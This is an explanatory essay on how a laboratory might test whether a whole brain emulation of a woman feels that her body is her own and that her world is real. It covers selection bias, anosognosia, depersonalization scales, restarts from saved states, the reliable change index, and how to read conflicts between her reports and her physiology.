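| Variants tested | Expected best score | Expected true state, correlation 0.5 | Expected true state, correlation 0.8 |
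|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The company has still done better than if it had picked a variant at random, but it would be a mistake to advertise the 3.2. The more variants the company tests, the more the chosen variant's score exaggerates its true state. Schools see a mild form of this when they retest their best pupils, whose average usually falls because some of them were lucky the first time.

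A fault that affects only a few variants could do more harm. Suppose an error makes ten of the 1,000 give everything the highest possible rating. The company would almost certainly choose one of those ten. If the error has nothing to do with how they feel, the chosen variant would on average feel no better than the rest, and it would be unable to complain.

Choosing the variant whose score is closest to the woman's baseline would avoid rewarding cheerfulness, but a close match would be weak evidence that the variant's true state matched hers. Among 1,000 variants, one would probably match an average baseline score almost exactly. If scores and true states had a correlation of 0.5, the true states of variants with that score would still have a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 among all the variants.

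The company should therefore hold back some tests when it selects a variant and use them only on the one it chooses. These new questions would reveal a score that was due to luck, but not a variant that rates everything highly, so the company would also need tests that don't depend on ratings.

### Unawareness of a deficit

Some people are sincerely and completely wrong about their own bodies. After a stroke, a patient whose left arm is paralysed may insist that it works, even after a doctor has shown him several times that it doesn't. Neurologists call this anosognosia. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, note that some patients, when asked to clap, claim to have done so. Anosognosia is common at first and usually passes. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection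 syndrome*, cite rates of 32 percent in the earliest phase, 18 percent within the first week and 5 percent at six months among patients with damage to the right side of the brain.

Pacella and colleagues compared brain scans of 95 patients who were unaware of their paralysis with scans of 79 who knew about it. Damage to connections between regions predicted unawareness better than damage to the regions themselves, and the two together predicted it best. These connections belonged to three systems, which help people monitor movement, notice what is important and update beliefs about themselves.

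This result is a problem for anyone building an emulation, because connections are easy to miss when reconstructing a brain. Linssen and Koene point out that reconstructions of a fruit fly larva's brain had missed some synapses, and warn that such omissions in a person could erase memories. If omissions weakened certain pathways, the emulated woman might sincerely report that she had just waved even though she could not lift her arm.

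People can be unaware of weakness in their own bodies without having permanent brain damage. Before some operations for epilepsy, doctors inject a drug that briefly shuts down one half of the brain and weakens the opposite side of the body. Simioni and colleagues describe a study by Gilmore and colleagues in which all eight patients remembered the weakness after the left half had been shut down, and none did after the right. Some patients may have noticed the weakness and then forgotten it, and later studies found a smaller difference between the two sides. Simioni and colleagues also describe a man who denied that his right side was paralysed until doctors stimulated his balance organs. He then acknowledged the paralysis for two days.

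How the staff ask also matters. Cocchini and colleagues tested stroke patients with damage to the left side of the brain, many of whom had trouble with language. An interview identified 2 of 20 patients (10 percent) as unaware of their paralysis. A test in which patients rated their ability to do things shown in drawings identified 12 of 30 (40 percent). Part of the difference may come from patients who could not manage the interview, but the results suggest that a conversation alone can miss this lack of awareness.

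The staff can easily check what the woman says about her movements by asking her to clap, asking whether she did, and comparing her answer with the body model's record. They have no such record of whether her hands feel like hers. A doctor can diagnose anosognosia because he can see that the patient's arm doesn't move, but if the woman lacked a sense of ownership and hadn't noticed, nobody else could see that it was missing.

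Depersonalized people usually make a different kind of mistake, if they make one at all. They know that their hands are theirs and that the street is real, and are distressed because it doesn't feel that way. We have little reason to doubt the feeling, but they may be wrong about what has changed. *Lifting the veil* (Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues, 2025) tested the common complaint that the world looks faded. In one experiment, 200 people viewed photographs with weakened or strengthened colours or contrast, and rated how real each one looked compared with everyday life. In another, 125 people moved a slider until each photograph matched their everyday experience.

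People with more symptoms of depersonalization and derealization gave much the same answers as everyone else. Kusztor and colleagues conclude that reports of a faded world reflect how people interpret their experience rather than a change in what they see. In the slider experiment, the evidence was weaker when they used only the three items about vision. The participants were not patients, and a photograph on a screen may look normal to someone whose surroundings seem lifeless. People with lasting symptoms may also have matched the photographs to a world that already looked faded to them, though the researchers consider this unlikely.

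If the emulated woman says that her bedroom looks washed out, the engineers may therefore waste weeks adjusting the colours. She could do the slider test before the scan and again soon after waking, while she still remembers the physical world well. If she chose much stronger colours the second time, her simulated eyes might be at fault. If she chose the same colours, the engineers should look for another cause, but should not conclude that she feels well.

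### Does an emulation have experiences at all?

The woman can make these errors only if she has experiences to describe. Philosophers and neuroscientists dispute whether an emulation would have any. Krzanowski and Krzanowski quote Sandberg and Bostrom, whose 2008 report described whole brain emulation in detail, as saying that an emulation would be "truly conscious the same way as a normal person". On this view, experience depends on what the parts of a brain do and how they affect one another, so a computer that reproduces those relations closely enough reproduces the experience too. Supporters add that if engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial ones that worked identically, the person would never act differently, and it is hard to say at which neuron their experience would stop.

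Krzanowski and Krzanowski list John Searle, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch among those whose theories conflict with the assumptions behind emulation. Searle argued that a computer model of a mind doesn't have a mind, just as a model of a storm isn't wet. Tononi and Koch hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of causes and effects. An ordinary computer chip has a very different structure from a brain, whatever program it runs, so on their theory even a perfect simulation might experience almost nothing.

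No functional test can decide between these positions, because both allow an emulation to behave exactly as the living woman would. She would complain about her arms, react to the knife and insist that she was conscious, and her simulated neurons would fire in the expected patterns. Supporters of the first position would call this excellent evidence of experience, while their opponents would say it was what a good model should produce. Linssen and Koene find no agreement on the moral status of such a being, or on which mental capacity would be enough to give it that status.

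## Which measures could be adapted, and how would a check be run?

Linssen and Koene have made the most detailed proposal for testing emulations, and it starts with the computing power they require. Engineers can make a model more faithful by shortening its time steps, dividing each neuron into more parts or including more of its chemistry. Each change takes more computing power, and halving the time step typically doubles the computation. Nobody knows in advance which details an emulation of a person needs, and several omissions could do damage together even if each is harmless alone. Linssen and Koene therefore want engineers to give the original person and the emulation the same battery of tests, and to use differences in the results to decide which details the model needs.

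The battery would cover both brain activity and behaviour. For example, a measure of synchrony would reveal neurons firing in unison, which can happen in a model just because the time step is too long. The behavioural tests include mazes, peg boards, memory tasks, story retelling and questions about the person's own past. Linssen and Koene also expect tests of the same ability to agree, so engineers can check the tests against one another. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

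Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change people's personalities, so they suggest giving the first battery of tests directly after the upload, under defined conditions, before the person's view of herself has had time to shift. This is good advice for testing memory and reaction time, but it works less well for feelings of unreality. A woman who learned an hour ago that she is an emulation may feel unreal from shock, and a fault that harms her gradually over months would not have affected her yet. A laboratory would therefore need both early and late tests.

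Linssen and Koene's examples include questionnaires about mystical experiences and spiritual change, but no measure of embodiment, presence, depersonalization or derealization. An emulated woman could therefore match her pre-emulation results on every test they name and still feel that her arms were someone else's. No battery is ready for use. Carboncopies (2025), the foundation where both work, reported that nobody had yet built a validated working model of any brain, even that of an animal with a few hundred neurons.

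### What each instrument would need

The next table lists measures that a laboratory might add. The suggestions are inferred from research on living people, and nobody has tried any of them on an emulation.

| Instrument | What to keep | What to rewrite | New validation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber hand statements | Statements about a numb or missing hand | The ownership statement, so that it is about her usual hand | Norms for daily life | They measure how readily people take on a new hand |
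| Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire | Separate scores for ownership, agency and change | References to a "virtual body"; add questions on self-location | Scores of living people in their own bodies, with and without lasting detachment | She could agree because a statement is true, whatever she feels |
| Peck and Gonzalez-Franco's questionnaire | Items on control and touch | Items that assume a second body, and the scoring | A new scoring formula, tested on new people | Feeling out of her body raises the total |
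| Presence questionnaires | Questions about whether a place is like a picture | References to "virtual" and "real" places | Ratings of many physical rooms | Real and virtual offices have received similar scores |
| Cambridge scale | Most items, with frequency and duration | The six-month period, and items that are literally true of her | Norms and retest reliability for a shorter period | The cut-off works poorly outside clinics |
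| State scales for dissociation | Ratings just before and after a change | Items that need a longer period, and observers' ratings of her face | Repeated ratings when nothing has changed | They miss symptoms that come and go |
| Proprioceptive drift | The whole procedure | Nothing | Her own range before the scan | Drift can occur without ownership |
| Skin response to a threat | The clap and deep breath as controls | The knife, in favour of something milder | Proof that the response depends on her brain | Arousal has many causes |
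| The N2, the brain's response to a frozen hand | Comparisons between normal and frozen movements | Nothing | Her responses to the same faults before the scan | Engineers may have fitted the model to produce it |

The Cambridge scale and its state versions are the best candidates because they need less rewriting than the other questionnaires. The Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire would be a useful addition for its questions about agency. The knife test is the least attractive because one person's response to it is hard to interpret and it depends on frightening her.

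A simple test of position sense may also be worth adding. Before their rubber hand experiment, Lenggenhager and colleagues hid each participant's hand and asked five times where the index finger was. People whose answers varied more tended to score higher on the Cambridge scale (rank correlation 0.47), whether or not they had a spinal cord injury. The team call this finding exploratory, but the test takes a minute, is harmless and could reveal a noisy position signal in the simulated body.

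### Three rewritten items

Researchers have already changed the Cambridge scale's time frame for living people, though they disagree about which items to keep. Jay, Nestler and colleagues (2016), in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used a "here and now" version with 22 of the 29 items. *The interaction of affective with psychotic processes* describes a version that covers the past few minutes and has only 19. The shorter version leaves out an item about familiar places looking as if one had never seen them before. That item would also be awkward for an emulated woman in a copy of her own bedroom, because she really would not have been in the copy before.

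Any new wording has to make sense both in the living woman's kitchen and in the virtual bedroom, or the two scores will not be comparable. It should also be about a feeling, and phrased so that no one could answer from knowledge alone. The three rewritten items below are unvalidated illustrations. The original veil item follows the wording in Hachette's *The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale* (2025), and the other two originals follow Lenggenhager and colleagues. The table shortens both Cambridge items.

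| Original | Rewritten | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| "It felt as if the rubber hand was my hand" | Whatever I know about my hands, they feel like mine | Removes the false hand and separates feeling from knowledge |
| "My surroundings feel detached or unreal, as if there was a veil" | I can see my surroundings clearly, but they seem distant or lifeless | Removes the word "unreal", and excludes a blurred picture |
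| "I seem to have lost some bodily sensations (e.g. of hunger and thirst)" | When I eat or drink, I feel as if I am only going through the motions | Keeps the estrangement and leaves out the missing stomach |

The engineers can look up whether the simulated body produces hunger signals, so they don't need a questionnaire for that. If the body doesn't eat, the third item could be about washing or dressing instead. Other items would be hard to answer only in some bodies. *The role of cognitive factors and personality traits* quotes an item about moving mechanically, as if one were a "robot". A woman who spends her afternoons controlling a robot in a garden might not know how to answer it.

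Researchers could test on living people whether the new wording separates feeling from knowledge. They could give volunteers headsets that show the laboratory through a camera, and tell half of them that they are looking at a computer model. If that half agreed much more strongly than the others that their surroundings seemed lifeless, either the item would still be measuring what people believe, or the belief would have changed how the room felt. A second study would need to show that the new items distinguish patients with depersonalization from other people as well as the old ones do.

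Another reason to ask the emulated woman for her own description first is that even a well-tested questionnaire could miss part of her experience. Jay and colleagues gave magnetic brain stimulation to seven patients with depersonalization, who said the scales did not always capture the changes they experienced. One patient felt more awake after his first session and later found strangers' faces threatening on the train home.

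### From the living woman to the emulation

The check would begin months before the scan. The living woman would complete the questionnaires several times, on good days and bad ones, so that the staff would know how much her scores varied when nothing important had changed. She would also do the tests of position sense, intentional binding and skin conductance, using the equipment and timings the staff planned to reproduce in the simulation.

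She would then repeat everything in a headset, with the virtual body and bedroom that her emulation was going to use. This second baseline helps to separate the effect of the planned body from the effect of everything else:

total change = (virtual body in life − own body in life) + (emulation − virtual body in life)

Suppose she scores 4 percent on the state version of the Cambridge scale in her own body, 12 percent in the headset and 30 percent as an emulation. The virtual body and room would account for 8 points of the 26-point rise. The other 18 would come from the brain model, from her knowledge of what she is, or from signals she had in the headset but has now lost. In the headset she can still feel her heartbeat and the weight of her real arms, so the headset baseline probably underestimates the harm a poor simulated body can do.

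On the day she wakes, the staff would test her with a few state measures and no threats, following Linssen and Koene's advice to test early. They would repeat these measures after a week and give her the full set of questionnaires after a month. By then, a one-month version of the Cambridge scale would cover only her life as an emulation.

A normal result means little unless the measures could have detected a problem. The staff would therefore test them by deliberately introducing mild faults, with her general consent but without telling her when. In one session, touch signals might reach her 200 milliseconds later than usual for ten minutes, while a matching session would have no delay. If the measures can detect the delay, her ownership ratings should usually be lower in the faulty session. If the delay had no effect, they would be lower in five out of five pairs of sessions only 3 percent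 of the time (1 in 32), and in at least nine out of ten pairs about 1 percent of the time.

She would probably notice the delay and guess that she was supposed to dislike it. Some sessions should therefore contain a harmless change that is just as noticeable, such as a different colour of curtain. If her hands seemed less like her own after that too, she would be reacting to noticing a change. The staff should also try removing delays, because an extra 200 milliseconds might make little difference to someone whose touch was already very late.

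Carboncopies uses similar reasoning in its Brain Emulation Challenge, in which researchers try to reconstruct artificial brains whose correct structure the organisers already know. Linssen and Koene go further and suggest comparing emulations that have different time steps or numerical precision. That would show which tests are sensitive to faults in the brain model. But it would alter the woman's brain rather than the signals that reach it, so it should come later and needs a stronger justification.

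People who don't know which sessions contained a fault should score the results. For the interviews, the staff could remove every reference to the scan and mix the woman's transcripts from before and after it with those of living patients. Two clinicians would then rate all the transcripts separately. Someone outside the company should write down beforehand which results will count as a problem. If the staff looked at ten independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

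The whole check would then need repeating, perhaps every few months and after any change to the software. Jay and colleagues gave patients the state scale immediately before and after each session in a course of up to 20, so frequent use is practical. But routine checks should be short, since the questions can prompt symptoms.

### Restarting from a saved state

Repetition changes how people perform on tests. Blampied (2022) writes in *Reliable change and the reliable change index* that psychologists usually assume symptom questionnaires don't have practice effects, but know that tests of learning and thinking do. The usual remedy is a control group. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* gives a formula that subtracts the control group's average gain from each patient's gain. If untreated people gained an average of 4 points on a second attempt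 and a patient gained 6, the patient's adjusted gain would be 2 points.

Linssen and Koene discuss backups as insurance, which would let a company restore an earlier version of someone after a disaster at its data centre. A laboratory could use the same technique for testing by saving the woman's state on her first morning and starting each test from it. She would not remember earlier tests, and would not have learned the task or got used to the knife.

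The staff could then start two runs from the same state, with the touch delay in only one of them. This is impossible with a living person, who has to go through one condition after the other. The staff could also repeat the same test many times unchanged. If the model included some of the randomness of real neurons, her scores would vary a little, and the spread would directly measure the error in them. With a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, two scores would have to differ by more than about 8 points before the staff attributed the difference to anything but chance. Without any randomness, identical runs would give identical answers, so repeating the test would add no information.

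The method has limits even as a measurement. The restarted woman would still remember the tests she took before the scan. The spread between runs would also leave out her ordinary day-to-day variation. If every run began on her first morning, the staff would never find out how she felt after a year.

The moral problem is more serious. If the staff threaten her in twelve runs, a person is frightened twelve times, even if she remembers only one of them afterwards. A patient who feels the surgeon's knife is in pain during the operation, even if she later forgets it. Restarting also prevents her from habituating to the threat. If fear faded on the same 1/*n* curve as in Tacikowski and Ehrsson's experiment, twelve threats in a row would add up to about 3.1 times the fear of the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/12), while twelve restarts would add up to twelve times the fear of the first.

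The staff would also have to decide what happens to each run after the test. If they end a run after ten minutes and continue from the saved state, one view is that the woman has lost ten minutes of memory, and another is that somebody has died. The second view is harder to dismiss if the run has lasted for weeks.

Researchers who use virtual reality already face a weaker form of these problems. *Real Virtuality*, a proposed code of conduct for the field, includes informed consent, clinical risks and the limits of acceptable experiments among its main topics. It also warns that the creators of a virtual world can control a user's entire environment, which gives them unusual power to manipulate behaviour. Unlike the emulated woman, a volunteer can end that control by taking off the headset.

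At a minimum, the staff should tell her how many runs they plan and what the worst will involve, and get her agreement to the tests before they save her state. She should also be able to stop any run, including one whose purpose she doesn't know. Tests that use mild faults would probably meet these conditions. Repeated threats would be much harder to justify, because the staff would be causing real fear to obtain a skin response they could not interpret with confidence.

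### How large a change is reliable?

Suppose the woman scored 10 on the Cambridge scale before the scan and 45 afterwards. Clinicians judge such changes with the reliable change index, which Jacobson and colleagues introduced in 1984. It is the smallest change that chance is unlikely to explain, and Blampied's steps for calculating it combine into one formula:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

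No published study applies it to an emulation, so the calculation here is only an illustration. Ciaunica and colleagues found a standard deviation of 35.9 in their 622 people, and the scale's original research found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89:

1.96 × √2 × 35.9 × √(1 − 0.89) ≈ 33 points

The woman's score rose by 35 points to 45. That change is reliable, but a laboratory that used only the clinical cut-off of 70 would miss it. A man whose score went from 68 to 75 would cross the cut-off, even though a change of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

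The threshold depends heavily on the standard deviation and reliability used in the formula. The standard deviation of 18.3 in the next table comes from the 300 people whom Aponte-Soto and colleagues tested before the pandemic. Ciaunica and colleagues found an alpha of 0.93 in their own sample, and the reliability of 0.75 is an invented example.

| Standard deviation | Reliability 0.75 | Reliability 0.89 | Reliability 0.93 |
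|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 25 points | 17 points | 13 points |
| 35.9 | 50 points | 33 points | 26 points |

The woman's rise of 35 points is reliable in five of the six cases. The exception matters because the formula needs retest reliability, and 0.89 is an alpha from a single sitting. Blampied explains that many researchers use alpha for convenience, while a recent critic, McAleavey, thinks they should not use it for this purpose at all. Alpha does not reflect variation from bad nights and passing moods, so the true threshold is probably higher than 33. The staff need the scale's retest reliability before they can rely on the result.

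A low starting score affects the calculation in the other direction. The formula assumes error is the same size for everyone, but someone who scores 10 has answered "never" to most items and may well do so again. For her, a rise of 20 points might be more surprising than the formula implies. Taking several baselines would show how much her own score varies.

Blampied classifies a change below the threshold as "indeterminate", not as proof that the person is the same as before. If the woman's score had risen from 10 to 40, the staff could say only that the scale was too imprecise to show whether she had changed. Averaging four independent scores from before the scan and four from after it would halve the threshold, to about 17 points.

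The *Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (Sierra and Berrios, 1996) covers the last six months, which also makes it difficult to use soon after the scan. Lenggenhager and colleagues had the same problem with patients injured as recently as 45 days earlier, and shortened the period to one month. *Tracking Potentiating States of Dissociation* describes a single-patient study that made the same change. An emulation could use a one-month version if the living woman had also used it. The threshold of 33 points would no longer apply, because the standard deviation and reliability might differ.

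The state version could cover the first month but can't replace the longer one. In Jay's seven patients, the correlation between the two scores at the start of treatment was only about 0.3, calculated from the published figures. The patient with the highest long-term score (166 out of 290) had a state score of 36 percent, while another with 110 had a state score of 62 percent. Seven people are too few for a precise estimate, but a weak correlation is not surprising, because the longer version covers six months and the state version covers only how the person feels at the time.

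### When report and physiology disagree

By the end of the check, the staff would have the woman's account and her bodily and brain responses, each compared with her baseline. Her account may well conflict with the responses. Lenggenhager and colleagues classified 45 people by whether they agreed that the rubber hand felt like theirs and whether their hidden hand seemed to drift further after synchronous than asynchronous stroking.

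| Group | Ownership and drift | Ownership only | Drift only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Paraplegic | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetraplegic | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The two measures disagreed in 16 of the 45 people, including 4 of the 16 who were healthy. Some of this is noise, because the team counted any extra drift, however small, as an effect, and a person with no real effect would show some extra drift about half the time. Still, a laboratory that treated every disagreement as a sign of a bad emulation would have rejected a quarter of the healthy people.

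The next table gives a rule for each combination. All four rules assume that the woman's simulated body responds normally to a clap and that the measures detected the deliberate faults.

| Her report | Her bodily and brain responses | Provisional conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like her baseline | Like her baseline | No change large enough for these measures to detect | Repeat the check later |
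| Worse | Like her baseline | She feels worse, for a reason the responses don't reveal | Help her, interview her, and change signals without telling her |
| Like her baseline | Different | A fault that she doesn't notice, doesn't mind or doesn't mention | Check the body model, then her awareness of it |
| Worse | Different | A real problem, though perhaps not a single one | Correct one signal at a time and see whether both recover |

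The best outcome is for the measures to agree on a normal result, but that result is only as informative as the least sensitive measure. If the deliberate delays had to reach 300 milliseconds before her ratings or her N2 changed, the staff could not rule out a fault of 150 milliseconds. They should also make sure that the ratings and the brain signals are independent evidence. If a company had chosen this version of her for its cheerful answers and fitted its brain signals to old recordings, those choices would have produced the agreement.

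If the emulated woman reports feeling worse and her responses are normal, the staff should not conclude that she is mistaken. Some depersonalized patients have ordinary skin responses and still feel estranged. Reported symptoms can also improve without any change in arousal. Jay and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 17 patients had magnetic stimulation at one of two places on the brain. Symptoms eased in both groups, but only stimulation of the prefrontal site increased arousal. There was no sham treatment, so some of the relief may have come from expecting it. Even so, arousal was a poor guide to whether a patient felt better. The emulated woman's distress may come from expectations, from loneliness, or from a fault in a signal nobody measured. She needs help in any of these cases, and searching the touch system for faults may not help her.

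The opposite conflict, in which a result is abnormal but she feels fine, is easier to overlook because she gives the staff no reason to investigate. A weak response to a threat could mean that her sweat glands are badly modelled, or that she knows her arm is easy to repair. If her brain no longer reacts when her hand freezes, she may be unaware of a deficit, as some stroke patients are, and the staff should check whether her reports of her own movements are accurate. If they find a fault that doesn't trouble her or limit what she can do, she should decide whether they repair it, because the repair might make her feel worse and she has no other body to return to.

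When both her report and her brain responses are abnormal, they may have different causes. A delayed touch signal might explain the odd brain response, while an old tendency to depersonalization explains the estrangement. Her expectations could also affect both. The staff should correct the delay without telling her and compare that session with one in which they changed nothing. If her ratings and brain responses both recover only when the delay is corrected, the delay probably caused both problems. If only the brain response recovers, the engineers have fixed a real fault, but she still needs treatment for the estrangement.
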